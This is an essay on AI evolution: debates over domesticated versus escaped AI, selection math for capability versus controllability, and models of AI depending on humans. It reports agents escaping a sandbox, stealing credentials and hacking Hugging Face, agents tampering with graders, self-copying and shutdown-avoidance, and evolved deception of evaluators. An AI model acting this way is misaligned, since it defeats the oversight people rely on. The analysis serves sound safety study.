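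Drexler gives a reason to expect this difference. Every living animal's ancestors survived long enough to reproduce, so selection has favoured whatever kept them alive. Training adjusts a model's weights to improve its performance on tasks, and the model's own survival is not part of the score. Developers can store a model for a year and restart it, whereas an animal has to keep itself alive the whole time.

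Current agents fit Boudry's description less well than chatbots do. METR, which evaluates AI models, measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person and estimates the length at which a model succeeds about half the time. In March 2025 that length was about one hour for the best models, and it has risen quickly since. To finish a long task, an agent has to keep pursuing an aim, divide it into steps and try something else when a step fails, so "myopic", one of the words Boudry uses for AI goals, no longer seems right.

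Other parts of the description are more accurate. A person still chooses the agent's aim, and the agent can stop when the job is done, whereas an animal has to keep working to stay alive. Success at long tasks therefore shows that AI can pursue goals persistently, but not that it has anything like an animal's drives.

A temporary goal can still lead to some of the same behaviour as a permanent drive. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot sent to fetch coffee. It cannot do so if it is switched off, so it has a reason to avoid being switched off even if it does not care about survival for its own sake. Boudry finds this argument speculative and replies that chess computers have become far stronger than any human without becoming harder to control. But an agent with internet access and passwords has many more ways to respond to an attempt to stop it than a chess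 program, which can only choose moves.

A reader's comment under Boudry's essay describes what may be such a case. According to the comment, agents running on OpenAI models broke out of a sandbox, stole credentials and hacked Hugging Face over a weekend. This is thin evidence, and it does not establish why the agents did it. If they were only pursuing a task, Boudry could be right that they had no drive to survive, but the harm to Hugging Face would have been the same.

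Drexler accepts that AI systems can act towards goals and that Russell's kind of argument works for systems that pursue lasting ones, but he denies that every capable system has to do so. He proposes dividing the work so that some AI systems draft plans, people choose between the plans, other systems carry out limited tasks and still others check the results. This design may well work. But control will last only if developers keep choosing it, and customers will often prefer an agent that finishes the whole job without asking them anything.

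Boudry's view of deception follows from his view of goals. A moth whose wings fool predators leaves more offspring, but a chatbot that misleads a user gains nothing comparable, because its future copies do not depend on that conversation. Boudry thinks chatbots only appear to deceive, because they imitate the human writing in their training data.

This is fairly convincing for one conversation with a finished model, but much less so for breeding, where the number of copies does depend on performance. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent that fooled the test would gain offspring, as the moth does. Boudry and Friederich argue that selfishness would have to build up over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it, and Boudry cites evidence that models have been scoring better on alignment tests. The dispute then depends on how much such tests can detect, and Müller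 and colleagues doubt that behavioural tests can rule out rare catastrophic failures.

### If AI escapes

Boudry and Friederich are optimistic only if AI stays domesticated. They agree with Hendrycks that AI systems would be gravely dangerous if they reproduced without supervision and competed for computing time and money over many generations. Such systems would probably come to resist being switched off or reprogrammed.

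Boudry thinks some AI will probably go feral eventually, by accident or because someone releases it on purpose. He supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. Müller and colleagues want broader controls, including human approval before an AI system can deploy or host itself, and records of where its inherited parts came from. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, they think central human control over AI reproduction has to be "absolute and complete". Rana and Singh say regulators should assess the whole system around a model for its ability to evolve, as well as the model itself.

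Boudry doubts that an escape would mean the end of the world. He expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has gone on for decades without a real catastrophe. Parasites rarely wipe out their hosts, and predators rarely eat all their prey. Our ancestors were an exception and drove many large animals to extinction, but Boudry points out that those animals faced a much cleverer species, whereas we would have domesticated AI on our side against feral AI.

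One of Boudry's readers adds that feral dogs still behave more like pets than like wolves, because their ancestors were pets. Escaped AI might likewise keep some of the docility that developers gave it. This docility would help most in the early generations, before selection had much time to remove it.

The comparison with computer viruses is only partly reassuring, because people can understand a virus and write software to stop it. If feral AI became more capable than people, breeders would have to rely on domesticated AI that was equally capable and still under their control, even though such systems would be the hardest for them to check.

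## Why the breeder scenario is argued to be unstable

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry doubt that AI developers will keep control of AI as farmers have of cattle, which have not become better at escaping over thousands of years of controlled breeding. They think the breeder scenario can turn into the ecosystem scenario even if nobody wants it to, because gaps in control favour AI that slips through them, breeding for intelligence weakens the breeders' control, tests miss rare failures, and AI can evolve much faster than animals.

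### Gaps in control

The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, where Szathmáry works, argues that any imperfect control on reproduction selects most strongly for traits that defeat it. The Centre compares this to an antibiotic, which kills most of the bacteria in an infection but leaves any resistant ones to survive and multiply.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a million unauthorised copies of an AI program are running and 100 of them have a heritable quirk that hides them from a search. The search deletes 99.9% of the others, leaving about 1,000, so the hidden copies go from one in 10,000 to one in eleven. If the survivors multiply back to a million and the search runs again, hidden copies make up 99% of what is left. If each search deleted only half of the ordinary copies, the hidden ones would need fourteen rounds to become the majority. Strict but imperfect control therefore makes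 resistance spread faster than lax control does, although it leaves far fewer copies at first.

The comparison with antibiotics only holds if copies multiply between searches and at least one of them can hide. If people approve every act of copying, a cunning model can't multiply unless they choose to copy it. The comparison therefore applies mainly to AI that has already got loose. It also gives a reason to act early, because with 1,000 loose copies instead of a million, the chance that any of them could hide would be only about 10%.

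Doctors also slow resistance by combining drugs, since few bacteria resist several at once. Similarly, if one AI copy in 10,000 can hide from a search and one in 10,000 can get round a lock on computing accounts, only one in 100 million can do both, provided that the two abilities are unrelated. They may well be related, because a system that is generally good at solving problems could be good at both.

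The Brighter Side of News describes Tierra, a digital world that Tom Ray designed more than 30 years ago, in which small programs multiplied freely and competed for memory and processor time. Ray set them no goal. Some evolved into parasites, which skipped part of the work of copying and took what they needed from their neighbours. Their hosts evolved resistance, and then hyperparasites appeared. Cooperative programs also evolved, and cheats invaded them.

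Tierra's programs were far simpler than any AI system, so they are good evidence that selfish behaviour does not require intelligence. But Ray built them to copy themselves, while developers build most AI systems for other purposes. Tierra is therefore better evidence of what would follow an escape than of how likely an escape is.

### Breeding for intelligence

Farmers could select for milk and wool for centuries without losing control of their animals, because neither trait helps a cow or sheep escape. AI developers select for cognitive ability, which could help a system deceive people or get round restrictions. *Evolving AI* (2026), a blog commentary from The NESS, points out that nobody has ever bred an animal to be more intelligent than humans.

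Animal breeders have a standard formula for what happens to one trait, *Y*, when they select only on another trait, *X*:

change in Y = i × h(X) × h(Y) × r × σ(Y)

The selection intensity, *i*, measures how far the chosen parents are above average. It is 1.4 if breeders keep the best 20%, according to *Quantitative genetic analysis reveals potential to breed for improved white clover growth*. Each *h* is the square root of a trait's heritability, the share of the variation that comes from inherited differences. The genetic correlation, *r*, runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely inherited differences in the two traits go together. *σ(Y)* is the standard deviation of *Y*, which measures how widely individuals differ. *Genetic Parameters of Methane Emission, Feed Efficiency, Feeding Behaviour, and Growth Traits* uses a version of this formula to predict how selecting cattle on their methane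 emissions would change their feeding and growth.

Now let *X* be an AI system's capability and *Y* its controllability. As an illustration, suppose that developers keep the most capable 20%, that both values of *h* are 0.7, and that *r* is −0.3, so that more capable systems tend to be slightly harder to control. Then

1.4 × 0.7 × 0.7 × (−0.3) ≈ −0.2

Controllability falls by about 0.2 standard deviations in each round, although nobody selects against it. After ten rounds at this rate, the average system would be harder to control than about 98% of the systems the developers started with. If *r* were zero, as it roughly is for milk and opening gates, controllability would not fall.

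Nobody has measured the correlation *r* for AI, and it could be positive. A more capable model may understand instructions better, and Weston and Foerster expect it to be better at recognising attempts to trick it. As AI improves, the correlation might be positive while the main problem is that models misunderstand people, then turn negative once models are capable enough to evade people's control. In that case, a long record of models becoming easier to control would be weak evidence that later models will be too. The formula also assumes that many small inherited differences add up, so it suits repeated small modifications better than a complete redesign.

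Even if *r* is negative, breeders can select on a score that combines both traits. Plant breeders call this score a Smith-Hazel index when they calculate its weights from the traits' variances, correlations and economic value. In the illustration, developers could rank systems by capability plus 0.3 times controllability, with both in standard deviations. This is just enough to stop controllability falling, if the influences that are not inherited affect the two traits independently. Capability then rises by 0.62 standard deviations a round instead of 0.69, about a tenth less. Fish farmers face a similar choice between fast growth and efficient use of feed, and *The genetic correlation between feed conversion ratio and growth rate* finds that the result depends on both the weights and the correlation.

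This is fairly encouraging, but it requires a good test of controllability. The quality of the test matters more in this example than the negative correlation. An *h(Y)* of 0.7 means that inherited differences in controllability account for about half of the variation in test scores. If they accounted for only 1%, developers would have to give the test seven times as much weight to keep controllability steady, and capability would rise by only 0.27 a round.

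### Tests and deception

Developers mostly judge an AI system by its behaviour because they do not understand its inner workings well enough to judge it that way. Müller and colleagues call this "phenotypic" evaluation, after the biological term for an organism's observable traits, and argue that it can miss rare but catastrophic failures.

Suppose a model does something disastrous once in a million tasks. A test of 10,000 tasks has about a 1% chance of revealing the problem. If customers give the model ten million tasks a day, they can expect ten disasters a day. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in a million, a developer would need to run about three million test tasks without a failure, and those tasks would have to resemble what customers ask for.

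Boudry accepts that this is a risk but points again to breeders who managed without knowing genetics. But a dangerous dog can bite only the people near it, and breeders had time to notice and stop breeding from it. A hidden fault in an AI model is present in every copy, and millions of copies may be in use before anyone discovers it.

Deliberate or accidental deception makes testing harder still. Harris considers a population of programs whose reproduction humans fully control, and proves that its average fitness approaches the highest value any program can reach. The proof assumes that fitness has an upper limit and that every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a copy whose descendants will all be identical to it. If fooling human evaluators adds to a program's fitness on top of its real ability, selection favours programs that are both capable and deceptive.

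A small example shows how quickly this could happen. Suppose a weak, honest program leaves one copy each round, a program that is either capable or deceptive leaves two, and a program that is both leaves three. If the four kinds start in equal numbers, capable deceivers make up 79% of the population after five rounds and 97% after ten. By then, capable, honest programs have fallen to under 2%, even though people made every decision about copying and were trying to reward capability.

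The result changes if evaluators sometimes catch the deceivers. If a capable deceiver leaves no copies when exposed, it does worse on average than a capable honest program when evaluators expose it more than a third of the time. Breeders therefore don't need a perfect lie detector for honesty to spread. But the surviving deceivers will be the hardest to catch, so the detection rate may fall from one round to the next, as with resistance to antibiotics. The NESS raises a similar worry about sandboxes, that a deceptive system might convince its users it is safe and they would then release it themselves.

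Harris recommends deciding which programs reproduce by objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computational task, instead of by human judgement. This should work well for a program that sorts lists, but it is much harder to write a task that measures whether a system would let people switch it off when it mattered. A program can also exploit flaws in an objective test without fooling any person. Harris's model leaves out programs that adapt to human behaviour, and such adaptation would probably make the breeders' job harder.

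### The speed of AI evolution

For cattle, *Genetic Parameters of Methane Emission, Feed Efficiency, Feeding Behaviour, and Growth Traits* assumes a generation of ten years and divides the change per generation by ten to get the yearly change. A loss of 0.2 standard deviations per generation would therefore be 0.02 a year, and farmers would have decades to notice it. If AI developers completed a round of selection every month, the same loss per round would add up to 2.4 standard deviations a year.

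AI can also find useful changes faster than animals, because it can inherit what its parent learned and does not have to wait for a lucky mutation. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) compares this to bacteria that pick up resistance genes from unrelated bacteria. Similarly, a language model might work out what it needs to spread and look for existing code that provides it.

AI already takes part in designing its successors. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude was leading 26% of the company's model research and development (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026, *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*). "Leading" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while people supervise.

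*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, however, reports that most systems that improve themselves without human help soon stop getting much better. That suggests a runaway process is less likely within any one system. But developers keep releasing new models, and the same methods may achieve more with each one.

Breeders can keep control even when AI develops quickly, because they can use AI to speed up testing too. Their control weakens when new versions arrive faster than anyone can check them. If a thorough evaluation takes a team three months and a new version appears every month, the team can evaluate only one version in three. The developer then has to slow down, hire more teams or release versions that nobody has thoroughly evaluated.

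### The exchange of July 2026

Boudry disputed these arguments in a commentary in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. He agreed that uncontrolled AI evolution would be a serious threat, but thought Müller and colleagues had exaggerated how close it was. The journal published their reply on 2 July 2026.

Much of the reply is about how to act when experts disagree. Müller and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle of the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. They argue that policy should address the worst outcome in the range of expert opinion, since some experts think AI could cause the collapse of human society.

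Boudry answered on his website that precaution can do more harm than good. He blames it for opposition to nuclear power, which prolonged the use of deadlier fossil fuels, and for delays to Golden Rice, a genetically modified crop meant to prevent vitamin A deficiency. But he accepts that a special rule for irreversible catastrophes might be reasonable.

The version of the principle that Müller and colleagues quote already mentions cost, so Boudry's examples do not refute it. They do count against the stronger claim that only the worst outcome matters, which could justify almost any restriction. The two sides are closer on particular measures. Boudry would also ban the release of self-replicating agents, a ban that would burden most AI users very little.

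According to the reply, AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit instructions, although this ability did not evolve. This weakens Boudry's claim that AI is fully domesticated, but a system that can copy itself is not yet a population that competes and evolves over many generations.

They also disagreed about a comparison with the COVID-19 pandemic. In the original paper, Müller and colleagues asked whether AI was approaching a "Wuhan moment", and Boudry objected that the virus came from a lineage that had evolved in the wild for a very long time. Müller and colleagues replied that they had meant that experts knew how new animal diseases could reach people, and that stricter rules could have limited the risk. Boudry doubts that experts knew every route, and thinks it will be equally hard to predict which escaped AI systems would cause trouble. If he is right about the AI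 systems, regulators could not list the dangerous ones in advance, which is a reason to restrict unsupervised copying in general.

Rana and Singh joined the exchange on 10 July with a more practical concern. They want regulators to carry out an "evolvability risk assessment" of the whole system around a model. One of their examples is Continual Harness, a method that lets an agent rewrite its prompt, skills and memory while it works, so the system that regulators approved may soon be a different one. They list five properties to assess. The Darwin Gödel Machine, the coding experiment in which agents rewrote their own code, already has several of them:

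| Property to assess | Darwin Gödel Machine |
|---|---|
| Creates copies or new instances by itself | Partly: agents write their successors, but the experimenters' software chooses the parents |
| Passes on prompts, memories, tools or code | Yes |
| Produces variation, for example by rewriting or merging | Yes |
| Faces selection by tests, users, markets or survival | Yes, by a coding test |
| Has access to outside resources, such as cloud computers | No, it runs in a sandbox |

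A regulator who only counted properties would rate this experiment as fairly dangerous, even though people could stop it at any time. The first and last rows seem to matter most, because a system that can copy itself and obtain its own computers no longer needs a breeder.

Rana and Singh's thresholds for release reflect this. A system could not acquire cloud computing by itself or deploy itself without supervision, and it would have to pass shutdown tests in unfamiliar conditions. These rules are clear, but most are prohibitions. Rana and Singh do not suggest how much variation or selection would be too much, so regulators would still have to decide that for systems that comply with the prohibitions.

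### Competition between developers

A single developer could breed for controllability, but competing developers may not. Boudry and Friederich doubt that even a ruthless market would favour selfish AI. The Brighter Side of News reports that Müller, Steels and Szathmáry disagree, partly because models pass through several stages of selection. A laboratory controls only the first stage, where it may choose its safest model. Other companies may then modify the most capable model available, and users may keep the product they enjoy most.

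The breeding illustration roughly shows the pressure on a careful developer. With a good test, a developer who keeps controllability steady gains 0.62 standard deviations of capability a round, and a rival who ignores controllability gains 0.69. After ten rounds, the careful developer is only about one round behind, and business from customers who care about reliability might easily make up for that. With the very poor test, the careful developer gains 0.27 a round and needs ten rounds to get as far as the rival does in four, a lag that few companies could survive for long.

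Better tests would therefore reduce the competitive pressure as well as catch dangerous models. Developers could also reduce it by slowing down together. Huamani and Ortutay report that several leaders of the AI industry joined a call to do so in September 2026. Careful developers would then avoid the disadvantage of slowing down first, but a developer who stayed out would gain an even larger advantage from the others' restraint.

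### Restricting AI replication

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry want to limit AI evolution rather than ban it altogether. KVAB's *AI wetenschappers en evolutionaire biologen waarschuwen voor autonome evolutie van AI* (2026), a press release from the Flemish academy to which Steels belongs, describes it as a useful way to find solutions that people would miss, as long as it stays inside a well-defined sandbox. Their proposals, summarised by The Living Library, target the conditions that let AI evolution continue outside a sandbox.

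The most direct proposal is to control copying by requiring human permission before an AI system can deploy or host itself. To control heredity, Rana and Singh would treat model variants as genetic material. People would have to record and review where merged models and adapters (small sets of extra weights that change how a model behaves) came from. Rana and Singh would also require records of prompts, memories and tools, and would have developers digitally sign each variant and be able to revoke it. If a fault turned up in one model, investigators could then trace its descendants, much as a vet traces the offspring of a bull with a genetic disease.

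The remaining proposals would change which traits selection favours. Routine tests would put deceptive models at a disadvantage, and licences, audits and staged releases would give people more chances to stop a bad model. However, any test that developers use to choose models also favours models that can fool it, a risk that Müller, Steels and Szathmáry themselves describe. Developers could reduce this risk by keeping some tests out of the breeding process and using them only to decide whether to stop, although they would still be tempted to adjust a failed model until it passed.

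The greatest difficulty is that Müller, Steels and Szathmáry want central control over replication to be absolute. That is imaginable for a model that runs only on its developer's computers, but not realistic for an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. Once thousands of people have the file, no authority can approve every copy or make everyone keep records. An unsigned copy works as well as a signed one unless the owner of the computer refuses to run it. Large cloud companies could refuse, but many models are small enough to run on a home computer.

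Governments could ban developers from publishing the weights of future models above a certain capability. But nearly every country with a capable developer would have to agree, and governments could not recall models already released. A ban would also make it harder for outside researchers to study AI. It would give great power to the few organisations still able to breed AI, and Open Forum notes that domesticated AI might serve only whoever owns the machine. A mistake by one of these breeders could affect far more people.

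Partial control can still be worthwhile. In the earlier illustration, there was a 63% chance that at least one of 1,000 developers would release a self-copying system within a year. If licensing reduced the number of developers to 100, the chance would fall to about 10% a year. The cumulative chance would still reach 63% after ten years, so partial control would mainly give people more time to develop better tests and defences.

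## Whether AI would keep humans because it needs them

People who expect to lose control of AI can still hope that it will keep humans, because someone has to build and repair the machines. In this kept-producer scenario, people are safe as long as AI depends on their work.

### Butler's horses and McLuhan's bees

The idea goes back at least to *Darwin Among the Machines*, Samuel Butler's letter to The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, in June 1863, less than four years after Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* was published. Butler treated machines as a new kingdom of life, descended from the lever and shaped by their usefulness to people as other life is shaped by natural selection. He expected machines to become our superiors, and people to become to them what horses and dogs are to us.

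Butler thought people might be better off that way. Machines would need us to build them, fuel them, repair them and turn their remains into new machines. They would depend on us as we depend on farm animals, so he thought it reasonable to suppose "that the machines will treat us kindly". If every other animal in Britain died and foreign trade stopped, a great many people would die too, and he thought machines would be at least as badly off without people.

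Butler's letter is partly a joke, and he ends it by calling for the destruction of every machine. He also points out the weakness in his own argument, which is that machines depend on us only until they develop reproductive organs of their own. He noticed that machines were already helping to make machines. In his novel *Erewhon* (1872), he added that something can have a reproductive system even if it needs help to reproduce, as red clover needs bumblebees.

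The Canadian media theorist Marshall McLuhan made the same comparison a century later. In *Understanding Media* (1964), he writes that people are the sex organs of the machine world, fertilising it as bees fertilise plants, and that machines repay them with wealth. He also writes that people have always played this part.

The bee is in a much better position than the horse. A bee gets nectar in return for each visit to a flower and is then free to go elsewhere, whereas a horse's owner decides what the horse does, whether it breeds and when it dies. Butler's comparison with the horse seems closer to a world in which machines are the stronger party.

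Without the satire, the argument rests on few assumptions, and it does not require machines to like people. If machines that ruin their producers also lose their supply of parts and repairs, the machines that last will be those that leave their producers able to work. Machines that could plan ahead would not need this selection process, because they could foresee that killing the people who repair them would leave them without repairs.

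### The life of a kept producer

AI could need some workers without needing everyone. If it needed people only to run power stations and chip factories, it would have no use for most musicians or anyone too old to work. It might keep a small, well-trained population and let the rest dwindle.

Needing humans would not guarantee that AI treated them well, either. People depend on chickens for much of their food and keep billions of them in miserable conditions, because a chicken does not have to be happy to grow or lay eggs. Butler, who believed that eating meat had added to the happiness of animals, wrote before factory farming. Misery probably harms human work more than it harms egg-laying, at least if the work requires thought, so machines might have to treat engineers rather well. They would have less reason to be generous to people doing simple work under supervision.

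Even if AI treated humans well, they might not be free. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky reportedly said of computers, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets". Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that even a kind AI that kept us this way would make us unfree. He relies on the philosopher Philip Pettit's view that people are unfree if someone else can interfere in their choices without regard to their interests, even if that power is never used, as with a slave who has a gentle master.

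Producers probably have more power than pets if they can refuse to work as a group and survive the consequences. Workers have won many of their rights by stopping work. If producers can't do this, their keeper's need for their work gives it a reason to make sure they never can. Slave owners needed their slaves' work, and they responded by guarding them.

Someone who rejects Pettit's view could say that people are free as long as nobody actually interferes with them. By that standard, contented producers would be free until they wanted to do something else with their lives. At that point the machines would have to interfere or go without repairs.

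### Failure as a reason to help

Butler's argument leaves out competition among AI systems. In the model of two populations with mutual benefits, every AI system gained from a thriving humanity, whether or not it helped, so the helpful ones died out. Helping can spread only if it gives the helpers a benefit that their competitors do not get.

Lo and Zhao (2026) open *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* with Butler's sentence about kindness, then look for such an advantage and find one in what happens after AI systems fail.

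In this model, an instance is a fixed amount of computing power, enough to run one copy of a standard AI model. Instances with the same inherited policy form a lineage. In each cycle of training and deployment, which lasts three months to a year, an instance behaves in either an aligned or a self-directed way. An aligned instance spends part of its resources on a service to people, while a self-directed one spends them all on making more copies. The inherited trait is *f*, the share of a lineage's instances that behave in the aligned way.

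Instances of one AI lineage share weights, data and infrastructure, so a flaw in the weights, a power shortage or a coordinated shutdown could make them all fail at once. Many of them will then survive only if somebody restores them, and people may prefer to restore the ones that have been helpful. Aligned behaviour therefore puts an instance at a slight disadvantage in every normal cycle but improves its chance of being restored after a failure.

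Suppose, for example, that a cycle lasts a year and one year in ten brings a failure. In a normal year, an aligned instance leaves 1.5 copies and a self-directed one leaves 2. In a failure year, people restore every aligned instance and no self-directed ones, so an aligned instance leaves 1 copy and a self-directed one leaves 0. The table shows the result of a typical decade, with nine normal years and one failure.

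| Aligned share *f* | Growth in a normal year | Growth in a failure year | Copies from one instance after a decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | × 2 | × 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | × 1.95 | × 0.1 | 41 |
| 0.4 | × 1.8 | × 0.4 | 79 |
| 0.7 | × 1.65 | × 0.7 | 63 |
| 1 | × 1.5 | × 1 | 38 |

A lineage's size after many years is the product of its yearly growth factors, so the lineage with the highest average logarithm of growth eventually outnumbers the others. In the illustration this average is

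I(f) = 0.9 × log(2 − 0.5f) + 0.1 × log(f)

It is highest when a small increase in *f* loses as much in normal years as it gains in failures, so 0.45/(2 − 0.5f) = 0.1/f, which gives f = 0.4.

A self-directed instance leaves an average of 1.8 copies a year and an aligned one only 1.45, but a lineage with no aligned instances disappears in the first failure, so single-year averages don't show which lineage will win. The mixed lineage wins even if no AI system understands this or cares about people.

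The mixture requires instances to behave independently, but copies of one model may well all behave alike. Lo and Zhao find that selection then favours either full alignment or none. In the illustration it favours full alignment, which seems better than 0.4 but is more fragile. If self-directed instances could restore themselves well enough to leave just 0.08 copies each in a failure year, a lineage with no aligned instances would grow faster.

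### Accuracy and independence

The benefit of helping depends on people restoring the right instances and on AI being unable to restore itself. When restoration is the only help that people give, Lo and Zhao show that selection favours the share

f = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)k/(2s − 1)

or zero if the result is negative, and 1 if it is greater than 1. Here *p* is the chance of a failure in each cycle and *c* is the cost of helping, as a fraction of normal growth. People restore an aligned instance with probability *s* and a self-directed one with probability 1 − s. The last quantity, *k*, is AI's ability to restore itself divided by people's ability to restore it.

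The first term is the value of the insurance. In the illustration *p* is 0.1 and *c* is 0.25, so it equals 0.4. The second term subtracts the help that goes to the wrong instances. If people are right 95% of the time, the best share falls to 0.35, and at 80% it falls to 0.1. Below about 76% the best share is zero, so people who judged correctly three times out of four would get no aligned behaviour. If the chance of failure were 2% per cycle and *c* were 0.1, people would have to be right more than about 86% of the time for the best share to be above zero.

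The third term subtracts AI's ability to restore itself. In the illustration, if self-directed instances can restore themselves well enough to leave about 0.31 copies each in a failure year, the best share is zero even when people never make a mistake. (The formula assumes that self-restoration helps aligned instances equally, which puts the limit at k = 0.44.) Without human help, such a lineage would still lose over two thirds of its instances in every failure. In this model, the incentive to be kind can vanish long before machines can reproduce alone, whereas Butler expected them to be kind until then.

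AI could also use resources to become independent. In the illustration, an instance gives up a quarter of its normal growth to earn one restored copy from people. If using the same resources for backup computers would restore more than one copy, selection stops favouring alignment altogether and favours the backups instead. Because both provide the same protection, selection favours only the one that takes fewer resources, so there is no gradual decline to warn anyone.

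Even without better backups, AI could become too numerous for people to matter. Suppose people can restore at most 1,000 copies after each failure, and only one instance in 100 would survive without their help. With 1,000 instances, the best share of aligned instances is about 0.39. With 22,000 it is about 0.2, and beyond about 44,000 it is zero, because each instance can expect too little help to make alignment worthwhile. The lineage would reach that size without human help, because nine doublings and a 99% loss still multiply it about fivefold in a typical decade.

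That result is rather alarming, since few people would call a population independent if it lost 99% of its members without human help. However, it applies only to help in limited supply, such as technicians and spare chips. Lo and Zhao separately treat help such as a software patch, which can repair a million copies as easily as one.

Rewards in normal years work better than rescue. If people also give helpful instances extra computing power or money, full alignment becomes the best policy once the reward, multiplied by 2s − 1, at least equals the growth lost by helping, where s is how often people judge helpfulness correctly. In the illustration, the reward would need to be worth 25% of normal growth if judgement were perfect, and about 42% if it were right 80% of the time. Rewards work however well AI can restore itself, as long as people can keep providing them as the number of systems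 grows.

### The cost of checking

Someone also has to find out which systems deserve help. Suppose checking one system properly costs a person £10 and brings £1,000 of benefits, spread evenly over a million people. Everyone would gain if everyone checked, but each person gets back only a tenth of a penny from their own check.

Lo and Zhao model this with two inherited types of human. The careful type makes an extra effort to direct its help towards aligned AI, and the other helps indiscriminately. If both benefit equally from aligned AI, the careful type has fewer descendants and eventually disappears, and so does aligned behaviour. If careful people keep some of the benefit for themselves, they can survive, but only if there are enough of them at the start. If there are too few, AI systems have no incentive to help anyone, so being careful brings no private benefit.

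The role of human genes is the least convincing part of the model. People decide whether to inspect AI systems through laws, budgets and company policies, which can change within a year, while selection among humans takes many generations. Taxing everyone to pay inspectors is also a well-known solution to this kind of problem. Lo and Zhao acknowledge that real institutions are more complicated than their two types. But people still have an incentive to let others pay, and so do countries. A country that skipped the inspections would save money and still enjoy most of the safety its neighbours paid for.

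### Help that is not enough

An AI population can go on helping people and still destroy them. In the model, aligned activity makes the human population grow faster and self-directed activity makes it grow more slowly, and both effects become stronger as AI becomes more numerous relative to people. If there is no limit to that influence, humans need an aligned share above

harm/(harm + benefit)

where the two quantities are the effects of one self-directed and one aligned instance. If they are equal, people need more than half of all instances to be aligned, and the 0.4 in the illustration is too little. If a self-directed instance does only half as much harm as an aligned one does good, people need just over a third, and 0.4 is enough.

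Selection won't necessarily settle on a share above this level, because it favours whatever makes AI lineages grow fastest, regardless of what people need. Lo and Zhao tried 400,000 random combinations of failure rate, cost, accuracy and required share, assuming that AI could not restore itself. Selection favoured a high enough share in 2.4% of them. A reward worth 20% of normal growth raised this to 36%, and more favourable ranges for all four quantities raised it to 99.7%. These percentages are not the odds of human survival, because the ranges are guesses about quantities nobody has measured. But they suggest that several of the quantities would need to be favourable to people at once.

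If the aligned share is too low, the outcome depends on whether AI can restore itself. Lo and Zhao prove that AI cannot drive the human population to zero if it cannot restore itself, people's ability to restore it shrinks along with their numbers, and its influence on human growth has an upper limit. In one simulation, the aligned share was 0.2, below the 0.32 that people needed. AI multiplied and the human population fell. With fewer people to repair the damage, each failure destroyed more of the AI population, until it collapsed and the human population recovered. Then AI began to grow again.

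This part of Butler's argument holds up best, but it offers little protection. A population that never reaches zero could still fall from billions to thousands, and in the model it would do so repeatedly. The protection also works only if AI harms people gradually, because a shortage of repairers would come too late to stop a single act that kills nearly everybody before the next failure.

If AI can restore itself and grow without people, the result may depend on luck. A larger human population can restore more AI, so AI has more reason to help it, and it grows further. A shrinking population becomes less useful to AI and shrinks faster. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 simulations from one starting point, varying only when failures happened. In 52% of them, the aligned share reached the level that people needed within ten human generations. One successful run had five failures in the first human generation,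 which held AI back while the human population grew, whereas an unsuccessful run had only one in that period.

### When human control ends

At present people do not have to rely on AI's need for them, because they decide which systems to copy. A hopeful plan is to breed helpful AI now and rely on mutual dependence later. Lo and Zhao examine both parts of this plan.

In the first half, people reduce how many copies a system leaves if they judge it to be self-directed. Harsher penalties do not always produce better behaviour. Suppose that evaluators are wrong 10% of the time, and that helping people reduces a system's growth by 10%, faking helpfulness by 15% and escaping human control by 20%. Genuinely helpful systems then do best only if the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. If the penalty is weaker, openly selfish systems do best. If it is stronger, fakers do best, because evaluators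 sometimes punish a genuine helper by mistake but never punish a successful fake.

More accurate evaluation would solve this. If evaluators were wrong only 5% of the time and the other numbers stayed the same, genuine helpfulness would win under any penalty above about 11%. Such accuracy may be hard to achieve. Lo and Zhao cite a capability test at OpenAI in 2026 in which roughly 1,200 AI agents spent much of their effort understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. About 700 of them took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, evidently the one that Boudry's reader described. The test is much better evidence than a reader's comment, although it concerns agents trying to score well rather than lineages competing over many generations.

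The behaviour that people bred into AI lasts after control ends only if something continues to reward it. Suppose helping people reduces an AI system's growth by 5% per AI generation, there are 50 AI generations in one human generation, and people help all AI systems equally, whether or not the systems help them. The ratio of fully aligned systems to self-directed ones then falls to about 8% of its starting value in one human generation.

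If people do favour helpful systems, but not strongly enough, the decline can be much slower and harder to notice. In three sets of simulations, the aligned share averaged at least 87% during the first human generation after control ended, although it was heading for between 20% and 48%. It typically took 12 to 45 human generations to get close to those levels. People could therefore give up control, live happily with AI for a lifetime and wrongly conclude that the arrangement was stable.

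### Whether people would stay useful

All of this assumes that AI needs something from people. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, doubts that it will for long. He argues that reciprocity lasts only while both sides can benefit. People often cooperate with one another but rarely with ravens, because ravens have little to offer them. For the same reason, highly capable AI systems might cooperate with each other and leave people out.

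Hendrycks accepts that very unequal partners can live together, citing corals and the algae inside them. The coral supplies shelter and the compounds the algae need for photosynthesis. In return, the algae produce oxygen, help remove waste and pass the coral up to 90% of the organic material they make.

Corals keep algae to make food for them, and the algae's position is secure only because corals cannot photosynthesise. But when the sea becomes too warm, corals expel their algae and turn white, and many then starve. A keeper that needs its producers may still expel them under stress, even when losing them is fatal.

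Hendrycks suggests preserving a partnership between people and AI by building AI that can function properly only if people are doing well. In Lo and Zhao's terms, this would artificially keep AI's ability to restore itself near zero. Hendrycks calls this dependence an artificial imposition and expects evolution to get around it eventually, since a variant that worked without people would have an advantage over variants that needed them. The dependence could still be useful temporarily, while relations between people and AI are least settled.

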